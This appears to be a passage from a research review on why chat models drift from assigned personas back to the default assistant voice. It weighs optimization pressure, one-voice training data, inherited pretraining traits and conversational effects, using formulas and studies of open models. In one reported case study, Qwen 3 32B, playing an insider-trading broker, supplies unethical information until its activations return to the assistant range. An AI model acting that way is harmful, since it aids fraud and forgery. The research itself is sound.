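So the graders available to most developers are poor judges of whether a reply is in character, but that doesn't show that they prefer the assistant. The worse reply in a pair might be bland and assistant-like or a clumsy imitation of the character, and the scores do not distinguish the two. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 71 pairs, which is small enough that even the lowest score could be due to chance. If the errors are random, there is no consistent gap for optimization to amplify. A direct test would compare reward models' scores for the same advice in Brannock's voice and in the assistant's, under a prompt that asks for Brannock.

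The inference is also weak because the formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't be used to predict behavior on persona prompts if training included none. In that case, reversion would have to spread from ordinary prompts to persona prompts through the weights that all prompts share. This is plausible, since the effects of Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training carried over to topics they had held out, but how far reversion spreads depends on which prompts are in the training data.

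### A reward that checks only the answer

In RLVR, no grader compares voices, but the reward can still favour the voice in which the model answers correctly more often. *PerMix-RLVR* calls this effect a "style competence filter" and derives its size.

The derivation splits a reply into a style s and a line of reasoning z that determines the answer. The starting model picks a style with probability q(s), then a line of reasoning with probability q(z|s). A persona prompt changes only q(s). The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the reweighting formula, every right line of reasoning has its probability multiplied by exp(1/k) and every wrong one by 1, before rescaling. Let m(s) be the starting model's accuracy on the problem in style s. Adding up over all lines of reasoning in that style gives

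p\*(s) = q(s) × [m(s) exp(1/k) + 1 − m(s)] / Z.

The bracket grows with m(s), so training shifts probability toward the styles in which the model tends to be right.

Suppose that the model, prompted to be Brannock, again starts in character 80 per cent of the time, and that in the assistant's orderly voice it solves a problem 90 per cent of the time. How often it stays in character after training depends on how well it does the problem as Brannock:

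| Accuracy in character | Inverse temperature 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| 5% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| 0% | 61% | 0.02% | practically 0% |

Unlike the effect of a grader's preference, the filter's effect levels off, except where the character never gets the answer right. Once pressure is strong, nearly every reply in either voice is correct, so the reward no longer separates them. The odds of the character's voice then settle at their starting value times the ratio of its accuracy to the other voice's. If Brannock is right 60 per cent of the time and the other voice 90 per cent, his odds fall by at most a third.

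Real differences in accuracy between personas may be modest. *PerMix-RLVR* reports results for 16 personas on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. Accuracy under the worst persona was 71 per cent of accuracy under the best for Llama 3.1 8B, and 93 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. If those ratios held on every problem, a persona that began with 80 per cent of responses would end with 74 or 79 per cent. But the ratios are averages, and the filter works problem by problem, so it could reduce a persona's share much more on problems where that persona almost never succeeds. The most obvious case is a character meant to be bad at mathematics, since the reward penalizes exactly the behaviour the prompt specifies.

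The paper treats style and reasoning as separate, which it presents as a simplification. In practice, style can affect correctness, because a gruff one-line answer omits the working that might have made it correct. The derivation also requires a KL penalty. Without one, as in several recent training recipes, any model that always answers correctly is optimal regardless of its voice, and the voice it ends up with depends on the course of training.

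*PerMix-RLVR* compares two released models told to answer as a kindergartener. A judge model rated Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training did not include RLVR, more childlike than the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50.2 per cent of pairs and less childlike in 33.0 per cent. The comparison measured how well separate answers expressed a persona. It can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models also differ in size, maker and training data, so the paper's controlled training runs are stronger evidence.

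### Does the argument cover supervised fine-tuning?

SFT has no reward, so there might seem to be nothing to over-optimize. If a model reverts after SFT alone, the optimization explanation would then look wrong or at least incomplete.

Defenders of the optimization explanation can reply that training can apply optimization pressure without a reward. Dierking and colleagues count additional SFT steps as pressure, and they saw one-sided SFT narrow a model's defaults much as RLHF and DPO did. The number of steps also matters in reinforcement learning. Under the idealized learning dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over training, so the ratio grows or shrinks exponentially.

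The reply is right about steps, but more SFT brings a model closer to the mixture of voices in its data without exaggerating that mixture. SFT minimizes the average of −ln p(y) over the example replies, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 51 per cent of the example replies to a persona prompt are in the assistant's voice and 49 per cent are in character, an ideal SFT run ends at 51 to 49 however long it lasts. Reinforcement learning at an inverse temperature of 100 would turn the same majority into 98 to 2. SFT produces reversion when the data contain only the assistant's voice, and then the data explanation accounts for the result at least as well.

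Optimization can still enter before SFT begins, through the choice of examples. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training on replies filtered for high reward approximates the reweighted distribution that reinforcement learning aims at. Suppose a developer samples eight replies to each Brannock prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. If assistant replies always score slightly higher than in-character ones, an in-character reply is kept only when all eight are in character. If 80 per cent of the sampled replies are in character, that happens for 17 per cent of prompts. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because the filter depends only on which reply ranks first. Even a gap of 0.0001 would produce a dataset with 83 per cent of its replies in the assistant's voice, and a gentle SFT run on that dataset would teach the model to revert.

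## The case that one-voice data are the cause

SFT copies the proportions of its examples, so the data explanation starts by counting voices. Suppose that 1,000 training conversations tell the model to play a character, and that 900 of the example replies are in the assistant's voice anyway. Let p be the probability that the trained model stays in character on such a prompt. Ignoring everything about the replies except their voice, the average loss is

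L(p) = −0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln(1 − p).

The slope of the loss, −0.1/p + 0.9/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.1, so at the optimum the model stays in character 10 per cent of the time. The loss there is 0.33, compared with 1.47 for a model that stays in character 80 per cent of the time and 0.47 for one that does so 1 per cent of the time. More training would therefore bring either model closer to 10 per cent, but going past that would raise the loss. For any number of voices, the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the data's proportions and the model's.

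A dataset can end up with 900 such replies without anyone intending it, because chat models now write most example replies. If a teacher model reverts to its own default persona, the student model learns to revert about as often.

The 10 per cent figure is an average that assumes the model cannot tell the prompts apart. If all 100 in-character replies came from fantasy games, the model could learn to play a wizard but not a mechanic. Conversation length could have a similar effect. If every in-character example ended after three turns and every longer conversation were in the assistant's voice, a model that matched the data would start as Brannock and finish as the assistant. That would explain why characters begin well and then fade, but to confirm it, researchers would need to count how often each voice appears at each turn in real training data.

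In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested the related prediction that SFT moves the variety of a model's answers toward the variety in its data. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective options as people do. They proved that the two rates can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the data and the model, so a model that fits its data closely must also match the data's variety.

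They then trained four small chat models on answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. In a second experiment, on computer programs, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and SFT reduced their variety toward the human level.

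Small datasets can still narrow a model. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started close to 1 but rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. Part of the reason is that models trained on small samples vary around the right answer. In the example above, two replies drawn from the data share a voice 82 per cent of the time. If one trained model never stayed in character and another did so 20 per cent of the time, they would average the correct 10 per cent, but two replies from the same model would share a voice 84 per cent of the time on average.

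The surveys measured the variety of opinions in multiple-choice answers, not voice or reversion. Like the Vendi score, the ratio doesn't show which answer is in the majority. Skobelev and colleagues also varied the number of examples and stopped each run early, so their result doesn't cover training for many passes over a small dataset.

### When no example assigns a character

If no training conversation contains a persona instruction, persona prompts contribute nothing to the loss. A model that plays Brannock perfectly and one that ignores him can fit the data equally well, as long as both answer ordinary questions as the assistant. The examples fit both the rule "answer as the assistant" and the rule "answer as the assistant unless the prompt asks for someone else", so which one the model follows depends on how it generalizes.

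A base model already matches its voice to descriptions of speakers, and SFT data are full of other instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs, so a model that learns to follow those might also follow an instruction to play a mechanic. But every SFT example makes the assistant's phrasing more probable by changing weights that all prompts share, and no example makes it less probable when the prompt describes someone else. The data explanation depends on this effect being stronger than the model's tendency to follow the persona description, at least once that description is many turns back.

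A decoding experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that the effect of a persona prompt is weakened rather than lost. At each step, they computed the model's scores for the next word with the persona prompt and again with a default assistant prompt, then amplified the difference. With strong amplification, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B in the role of a student who is bad at mathematics fell from 91 to 11 per cent. The persona prompt had been pushing the model in the right direction, but too weakly to change most answers. One would expect this if training had made the assistant's replies more probable under every prompt without teaching the model to ignore personas. But strong optimization could produce the same pattern, and some of the drop came from amplification harming the model's performance in general, since accuracy in the role of a good student also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent.

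### Four kinds of variety

Developers often call their training data diverse, but that can mean four different things, and only one of them directly varies the voice the model learns to use.

| What varies | Example | Effect on the model's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Tax law, sonnets, oil changes | None is necessary, since one voice can answer them all |
| Simulated users | A ship's mechanic asks about a bearing, then a student asks about algebra | Little, since the assistant is still the one who answers |
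| Teacher models | GPT-4o writes some replies and DeepSeek R1 writes others | Some differences in phrasing, but both teachers answer as assistants by default |
| Voice of the replies | The model answers as a mechanic, a vampire or a child | Direct |

Developers use the word "persona" for both users and voices, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1, describes a method that uses about 250,000 personas. The developers gave GPT-4o a persona, such as "a machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and asked it for a problem that such a person might pose. GPT-4o then wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. With this method, Brannock would be the user asking about the bearing, and the assistant would answer him.

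Five of the Tülu 3 datasets have "Persona" in their names, and together they supply 284,919 of the 939,344 SFT prompts, or 30 per cent. The personas belong to the people asking, so the names don't show that the assistant's persona varies. The datasets had the effect the developers wanted. When the developers left them out, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions about form, fell from 72.8 to 53.6.

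### What open post-training sets contain

Few developers publish their post-training data. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are exceptions, and both come from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding up the individual sources that *Tulu 3* lists gives this breakdown of its SFT prompts:

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
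| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% |

Half of the prompts are mathematics or code, where a character has little occasion to appear. Most of the general chat comes from 100,000 GPT-4 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Volunteers and paid experts contributed another 16,632 prompts. The developers generally kept replies written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to replace replies from weaker models and supply missing ones. They wrote only 24 examples by hand, and each appears ten times.

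*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main teachers for the model's reasoning version. QwQ-32B wrote new replies for code and precise instructions, with up to 16 replies for a single coding problem. DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies for general chat and safety. Sixteen answers from the same teacher may show a model several ways to solve a problem, but they probably all sound alike. Karouzos and colleagues likewise suspect that similar replies, rather than overlapping prompts, explain where this version's output narrowed.

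Both teams removed replies that mention other AI developers, so the remaining examples should contain few statements like "I'm ChatGPT", though they still share a manner of writing.

DeepSeek R1 can write as a mechanic if a prompt asks it to, so training data from only one or two teachers can still contain many voices. The variety depends mainly on how many prompts ask for it. *Tulu 3* sorts its SFT prompts by skill and source, and Ettinger and colleagues sort their preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts the same way. None of these breakdowns has an entry for role-play, for system prompts that assign a character, or for conversations with many turns. WildChat probably includes some role-play, since users ask chatbots for it, and Karouzos and colleagues note that the Instruct version of Olmo 3 trained partly on preference pairs with several turns, but neither source of evidence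 shows what share of the training data these kinds of examples make up.

The published breakdowns support the claim that open post-training data are mostly one-voice data, but they don't prove it. Because the datasets are public, a researcher could settle the question by classifying the voice of every reply and recording its turn number and whether the prompt assigned a character. This would also show whether the persona conversations resemble the invented example of 900 out of 1,000 or mostly stay in character.

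### Preference data can have one voice too

In DPO and RLHF, the effect on voice depends on whether the compared replies differ in voice and which voice tends to win. If both replies to a Brannock prompt sound like the assistant, the comparison doesn't directly favor either voice, and the balance stays roughly where SFT left it. When only one reply is in character, training pushes the model toward the voice of the preferred reply.

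The choice of candidate replies can limit which preferences the labels record. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), nearly all the answers from Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward self-expression, one of the cultural values under study. People could choose only among the answers they were shown, which skewed their recorded preferences toward self-expression. The study concerned values rather than personas, but raters also can't choose a convincing portrayal of a mechanic if none of the candidate replies contains one.

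The preference data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 have an unusually uniform source. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred reply, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. On ordinary prompts, Olmo therefore always learns to prefer Qwen3 32B's default manner. The developers paired the models this way to teach better reasoning, and the pairing might also help with personas, since the larger model is probably better at playing them. Qwen3 32B also judged general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

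Tülu 3 drew its candidate replies from many models but used a single judge. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the reply with the highest average became the preferred one. Instruction-following should reward staying in character, but the other criteria may not. For example, Brannock says that he told the captain in March, and a strict judge could mark that down as untrue. Suppose his reply scores 4, 5, 3 and 3 on the four criteria, while a reply that ignores the persona scores 5, 2, 5 and 5. The second reply then wins by 4.25 to 3.75, despite its low score for instruction-following.

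A different judge might not have helped. The developers trained models on ratings from five different judge models, and the average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. But the benchmarks covered skills and safety, so the judges could still have differed in how they treated characters.

Human raters may also share a taste. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model. To separate typicality from quality, they compared 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset in which both replies had the same rating for correctness. The more typical reply tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

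To see what this does in training, write the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α ln q(y), where u is the reply's real usefulness, q(y) is its probability under the starting model and α is the weight on typicality. Putting this reward into the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient k gives

p\*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/k) exp(u(y)/k).

For two equally useful replies, training therefore raises the starting odds between them to the power 1 + α/k, so the more probable reply becomes even more likely relative to the other, however small its initial lead.

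*Verbalized Sampling* presents typicality bias as a cause of low output diversity that lies in the data. This does not show that raters prefer the assistant, because "typical" here means probable under the base model given the prompt. After a prompt that describes a gruff mechanic, "Bearing's shot" may well be more typical than "Great question!" If we treat each voice as a single reply and set α/k to 1, a starting model that stays in character 80 per cent of the time will do so 94 per cent of the time under typicality bias. If the starting model stays in character only 40 per cent of the time later in the conversation, the bias lowers that to 31 per cent, or to 8 per cent when α/k is 5. Typicality bias would thus help the model stay in character where it already tends to, and speed its reversion to the assistant where it has begun to slip.

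These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. In the formula, the effect also depends on k, so even this argument about data relies on optimization to turn a mild preference into a strong one.

### Does the amount of one-voice data matter?

The best objection to the data explanation is that a model needs very little SFT to behave like an assistant. A base model will roughly imitate an assistant when given one sample transcript, and Skobelev and colleagues needed only about 3,000 examples to change how varied a model's answers were. If a few thousand examples are enough to establish the default persona, the other two million in a dataset like Olmo 3's can hardly be the cause of reversion. A developer who rewrote half of them in other voices would still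 have far more assistant examples than the default requires.

The objection is right about quantity, but the data explanation is mainly about proportions. Training on a thousand conversations in one voice has the same optimum as training on a million in that voice, and a model can learn a simple proportion from a small sample. The relevant proportion is the share of replies that stay in character when the prompt assigns one. If 500,000 such replies stay in character, 500,000 ordinary assistant replies to other prompts do not contradict them, because a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. By the same reasoning, a fairly small set of in-character conversations might be enough to prevent reversion, which experiments with persona-varied data can test.

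A model may also learn a default persona quickly and still be able to leave it. After 1,000 examples, it might answer ordinary questions as the assistant but still play Brannock for a hundred rounds, while after a million it might drop him by the tenth. One could test this by training the same base model on one-voice datasets of increasing size and having each resulting model play an assigned persona through a long dialogue. The Tülu 3 developers trained models on subsamples of different sizes from their SFT data and found that average performance kept improving up to the full dataset, but they measured performance on benchmarks such as grade-school mathematics and truthfulness. Results from long role-play tests of those models would bear directly on the objection.

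Finally, "very little SFT" can be misleading, because a base model may already have seen a lot of assistant data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, the 100-billion-token phase before post-training. A short SFT run could then bring out a voice the model had already learned from many examples. This answers the objection for Olmo 3, but it also means rewriting the SFT data alone might not remove the cause.

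## The case that neither is the main cause

A base model may have learned most of the assistant's character before post-training, from the many helpful tutors, consultants and advisers in ordinary books and websites as well as from any instruction data that developers mixed in. On this inheritance account, post-training merely selects from these characters. On the conversation account, the model reverts because of what happens after release, when the persona description loses influence or the user's messages call for another kind of speaker. If either account gave the main cause, changing the strength of optimization or the voices in the data would make little difference to how much a model reverts.

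### A character inherited from pretraining

The evidence for inheritance comes mostly from activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for every token. Lu and colleagues used them to locate the default persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they combined five prompts assigning the role with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model filtered out replies that did not express the role. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies to get one vector per role. Averaging the activations for replies to the same questions with no role assigned gave a default vector. The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the mean of the role vectors.

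Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If the default averaged (4, 1), a mechanic (1, 2) and a vampire (−1, 0), the mean of the two roles would be (0, 1) and the axis would be (4, 0). A reply's position on the axis would then be its first number, which is 4 for the default, 1 for the mechanic and −1 for the vampire. If the mechanic's first number rose from 1 to 3 over a conversation, his activations would have moved toward the default.

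In all three models, the axis was close to the previously described line along which the roles differed most. The default persona was almost at one end of that line, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions.

Moving activations along the axis also changes what a model writes. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Position along the axis therefore has some effect on whether a model takes up a persona, although this experiment didn't test how long the persona lasts.

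Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training by extracting it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 completions of each at every steering strength. Steering toward the assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, or claimed to be friendly, kind or helpful, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful human characters from pretraining and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, later.

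They also ran the base version of Gemma on the role-play replies that the chat version had written. The two versions' vectors for the same role were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But because both versions processed the same text, this shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, not that it would write them equally well or favor any of them.

The directions for individual traits form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for the traits of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text. They found each trait's direction by subtracting the average activations for an Alex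 with the opposite trait from those for an Alex with the trait.

Working trait directions could be extracted within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet adding them to the finished chat model's activations still brought out the trait. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the traits came through, mostly at the DPO stage, but did not erase the directions.

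A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results, although its earliest available checkpoint was already 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. But evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

Impoliteness is one of Brannock's traits, so this result suggests that post-training does not remove the traits a model needs to play a gruff mechanic. That fits Dong and colleagues' finding that amplifying a persona prompt can recover a character when the prompt alone does not. However, the study covers four traits, not whole characters, and none of the four belongs to the default assistant. It shows that pretraining supplies traits that make up personas, but not how one combination of traits becomes more likely than others.

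A stronger test of inheritance changes the pretraining and keeps the post-training the same. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. For some models, they added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each commenting on the document according to a written list of values. All the models then went through identical SFT.

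In a test built from moral dilemmas, the models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The other models, including one trained on the same reflections only near the end of pretraining, ranked learning and creativity highest. Early pretraining data therefore affected the assistant's values, even though the assistant persona came later.

The same study also limits what inheritance can explain. Minder and colleagues generated new SFT replies in the intended character and compared them with the original answers to the same prompts. They found that when the post-training replies do not match the character from pretraining, the model fails to connect the assistant to that character, and the benefits shrink. They call this step "persona binding". So a base model can contain a well-developed character that the assistant never becomes, and the content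 of the post-training replies helps determine whether it does. The experiments measured values and resistance to harmful requests, not voice or reversion, but the finding is closer to the data explanation than to pure inheritance.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes base models as having no default assistant persona. To test one, the researchers had to evoke a helpful assistant with sample dialogues, and they evoked a sarcastic character called Fred in the same way. After the model was trained on stories, whichever of the two more closely resembled a story character took on that character's behaviour. This supports the idea that an assistant can absorb traits from fiction. But if sample dialogues can evoke either Fred or the assistant, pretraining alone has not made the assistant the persona that the model reverts to.

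### What the user has just asked

The conversation account starts from the observation that models do not move toward the default at a steady rate. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations into embeddings and used them to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position (measured by R squared), but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

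Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. They add that the message depends on the earlier conversation, so some of the message's predictive power may come from that conversation.

The gap between the two figures arises partly because the change in position also depends on the previous message, which the prediction did not use. Suppose the latest message determines 65 per cent of the variation in position and the rest is random. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would account for 32.5 per cent of the variation in the change. Real users tend to stay on a topic, and if the effects of neighbouring messages had a correlation of 0.55, the share would fall to about 10 per cent. The lower figure is therefore what one would expect from a model that responds afresh to each message, but it adds little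 evidence beyond the high figure for position.

Technical questions, requests for checklists or edits, and practical how-to questions kept the models near the default assistant persona. Distressing personal disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it. This is why the therapy-like and philosophical conversations drifted while the coding and writing ones mostly did not. A constant pull toward the assistant does not predict this drift. The conversations began with no assigned persona, so under such a pull the models would have stayed at the default.

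A pull toward the default could still exist alongside these pushes. Suppose that on every turn a model closes 80 per cent of the gap to its default, while a distressing message pushes it 2 units away. Starting from the default, its distance would be 2 units after one distressing message, 2.4 after two and 2.48 after three, and would level off at 2.5. If the next two messages did not push it, the distance would fall to 0.5 and then 0.1. In this example, too, the latest message mostly determines the position. The regression therefore rules out a constant pull as the whole explanation, but not a strong pull that some messages overcome.

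In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a model did return from an assigned persona. A user told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's activations moved far from the default. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, brought them back. Once the activations were within the default range, Qwen refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently supplied unethical information before. The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor".

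They then repeated the conversation while preventing the activations from falling below a set point on the axis. Qwen still accepted the broker's role, but it refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A model can therefore play a part to some extent with its activations in the default range, so position on the axis does not directly measure whether it has kept a character's voice.

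The broker's return fits what Luz de Araujo and colleagues found when they measured reversion directly in long dialogues. Characters faded early when users made practical requests but lasted much longer when users interviewed them about their lives. By this reasoning, Brannock would have lasted through a long talk about his years at sea, but he faded because the user kept asking about filters and oil changes, the kind of questions an assistant usually answers.

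### Losing the persona description

Interviewed characters also faded eventually, so the type of question cannot be the only influence. Attention decay is another common explanation. The transformer networks behind chat models build each new word from a weighted mix of information about earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, a 200-token description of Brannock would have 20 per cent of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 per cent in one of 100,000. Real weights are far from equal, and a model can learn to give a system message more than its share, but the description does have to share the total with more tokens as a conversation grows.

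*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and suggested attention decay as a contributing cause. It also cites research in which models gradually stopped following users' instructions and went back to their default way of responding.

Length alone does not seem to explain drift in coding sessions. *ContextEcho* tested 23 models and found that some moved well away from the assistant's manner over long sessions, which complicates Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to it. When a session gets too long, the software compacts it by replacing much of the history with a summary. If length had caused the drift, compaction should have reduced it, but across 169 compactions the average score changed by only −0.03. A single reminder of the intended manner largely restored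 it. The study measured drift away from the default rather than reversion to it, but the results suggest that the information about the speaker in the context matters more than the context's length.

Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul test this more directly for an assigned persona. When the software dropped Paul's description after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when it re-sent the description every turn. In a test session, dropping the description shrank the instructions from 44,654 characters to 27,478. All ten sessions with only one automated check-in failed, and in eight of them the agent treated Paul as somebody else.

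When Fraile Navarro restored the description in time for the user's next message, all ten sessions stayed in character. In a separate test, he removed the description and restored it later in the same conversation, and all five agents then went from speaking about Paul to speaking as Paul.

Removing the description did not always make the agent disown its persona. In another 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the check-ins with a conversation in which a human engaged with Paul as a character. None of those agents treated Paul as somebody else afterwards, even though the description was missing. An agent's recent conversation can apparently substitute for its instructions for a while.

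The human conversations differed from the check-ins both in who was speaking and in how much they said about Paul, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An agent may also revert without showing it. When Fraile Navarro took the name "Paul" out of the user's greeting in the check-in sessions, none of ten agents visibly disowned the persona, but all ten said they were Claude when he asked. The count of 0 in 20 after human conversation covers only visible disowning, so some of those agents might also have answered as Claude.

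These sessions were short and all used one model and one kind of software. They show that a missing description can cause reversion and that the surrounding conversation can prevent or hasten it, but they do not explain why characters faded in the long dialogues, where the description was present throughout. The automated check-ins might still resemble practical requests in that neither gives a character much opportunity to talk about himself.

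### Why the assistant is the character that returns

The conversation account is strongest at explaining when a persona fails. The inheritance account explains where the default persona's helpfulness and calm come from. Neither explains why a model that stops playing Brannock becomes a polite assistant rather than another character, such as a ship's cook.

Attention decay would weaken any instruction, whatever character it described, but it doesn't determine which character the model moves toward. Paul's case is imperfect evidence that training determines this, because the software's own instructions remained after his description was gone, and they may also have suggested that he was Claude. But in the dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran, the only instructions told the model to stay in character, and its replies still moved toward its default.

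The effect of the latest message also needs an explanation. In ordinary text, a mechanic on a web forum who is as blunt as Brannock might answer a question about oil changes. In post-training data, the assistant nearly always answers it. If practical questions bring back the assistant because the model has seen the assistant answer so many of them, then the conversation triggers reversion, but one-voice data is the reason it does. Pretraining could have created part of this association, since manuals and advice columns are often polite too. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue conversations between a user and an assigned character, and checking whether practical questions move its activations toward the assistant end as strongly as they do in the chat version.

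Work on individual features suggests that the default persona may still be active during role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared Gemma 3 4B acting as the default assistant, playing one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story with characters.

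One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies from the assistant and from every assigned persona, including the dog. Another, linked to the idea of being an AI, was active in 47 to 98.9 per cent of replies, depending on the persona. Characters in stories had almost none of the assistant's traits. The researchers conclude that assigned personas, unlike story characters, keep a core of the assistant and add their own content on top.

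This would explain why a model reverts to the assistant, which is what remains if the additions weaken. Gemma can write story characters without the assistant's traits, but it doesn't fully drop those traits when it answers a user in the first person, which also counts against a simple form of inheritance. The difference most likely comes from post-training, which consists largely of first-person replies to users.

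Danilov and colleagues also found four features that, when amplified, make the assistant step in and comment on the persona instead of playing it. Three of them could do this even after the persona had replied, but only if the amplification covered at least part of a later user message. The switch back may therefore begin while the model is processing the user's message, which fits Lu and colleagues' result about the latest message. However, the experiments activated the features artificially, so they do not show that the same features cause ordinary reversion. The replies were only 50 tokens long, and the main results come from one small model, although the researchers confirmed the central findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

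*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a view that combines the two accounts, inheritance and conversation, with training. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character that the model fills in with patterns from both pretraining and post-training. When no human is steering the conversation, the character settles into whichever mode training reinforced most. Inheritance and conversation would then be part of the explanation, but the mode would still depend on post-training. The view does not establish whether the reinforcement came from strong optimization or from the uniformity of the replies.

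The optimization explanation also leaves room for the conversation itself to be a cause. Its arithmetic assumes that the starting model becomes less likely to stay in character and shows only how training could exaggerate that fall, while the conversation account addresses the initial fall. If a base model playing Brannock in a written transcript had only a 25 per cent chance of staying in character by the fifteenth turn, post-training would explain little of the loss of the character. Most of the loss would come from post-training if the base model's chance was still 95 per cent when the chat version of the same model had fallen to 25 per cent.

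The same test should record which voice replaces Brannock's. If a base model became a poet or another sailor as often as a helpful adviser, that would show that conversations can weaken a character without favouring the assistant. If it usually became a helpful adviser, that would be the best evidence yet for inheritance, provided that its pretraining data, unlike Olmo 3's, did not include large numbers of assistant conversations.

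## What openly released checkpoints show, stage by stage

To compare a base model with the chat model made from it, researchers need access to both, and preferably to the versions in between. The Allen Institute for AI released all of these for Olmo 3, and at least five studies have traced some property of the model from stage to stage. They measured the variety of the model's replies, its stance when giving advice, the strength of certain traits, one of the assistant's preferences, and the effect of short persona prompts. None followed an assigned persona through a long conversation.

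### One base model, three branches

Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and built three kinds of model from it. Olmo 3 Think writes out a reasoning trace before its answer. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly, and can call external tools. Olmo 3 RL-Zero applies RLVR directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The developers released RL-Zero so that others could study how the base model's training data affect reinforcement learning.

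| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million replies with reasoning traces, from two teacher models | 200,000 pairs | RLVR with no KL penalty |
| Instruct | Starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, then 2.2 million replies without traces, from several sources | 260,000 pairs on the same pool of prompts, plus pairs with several turns and pairs judged by GPT models | The same stage as Think |
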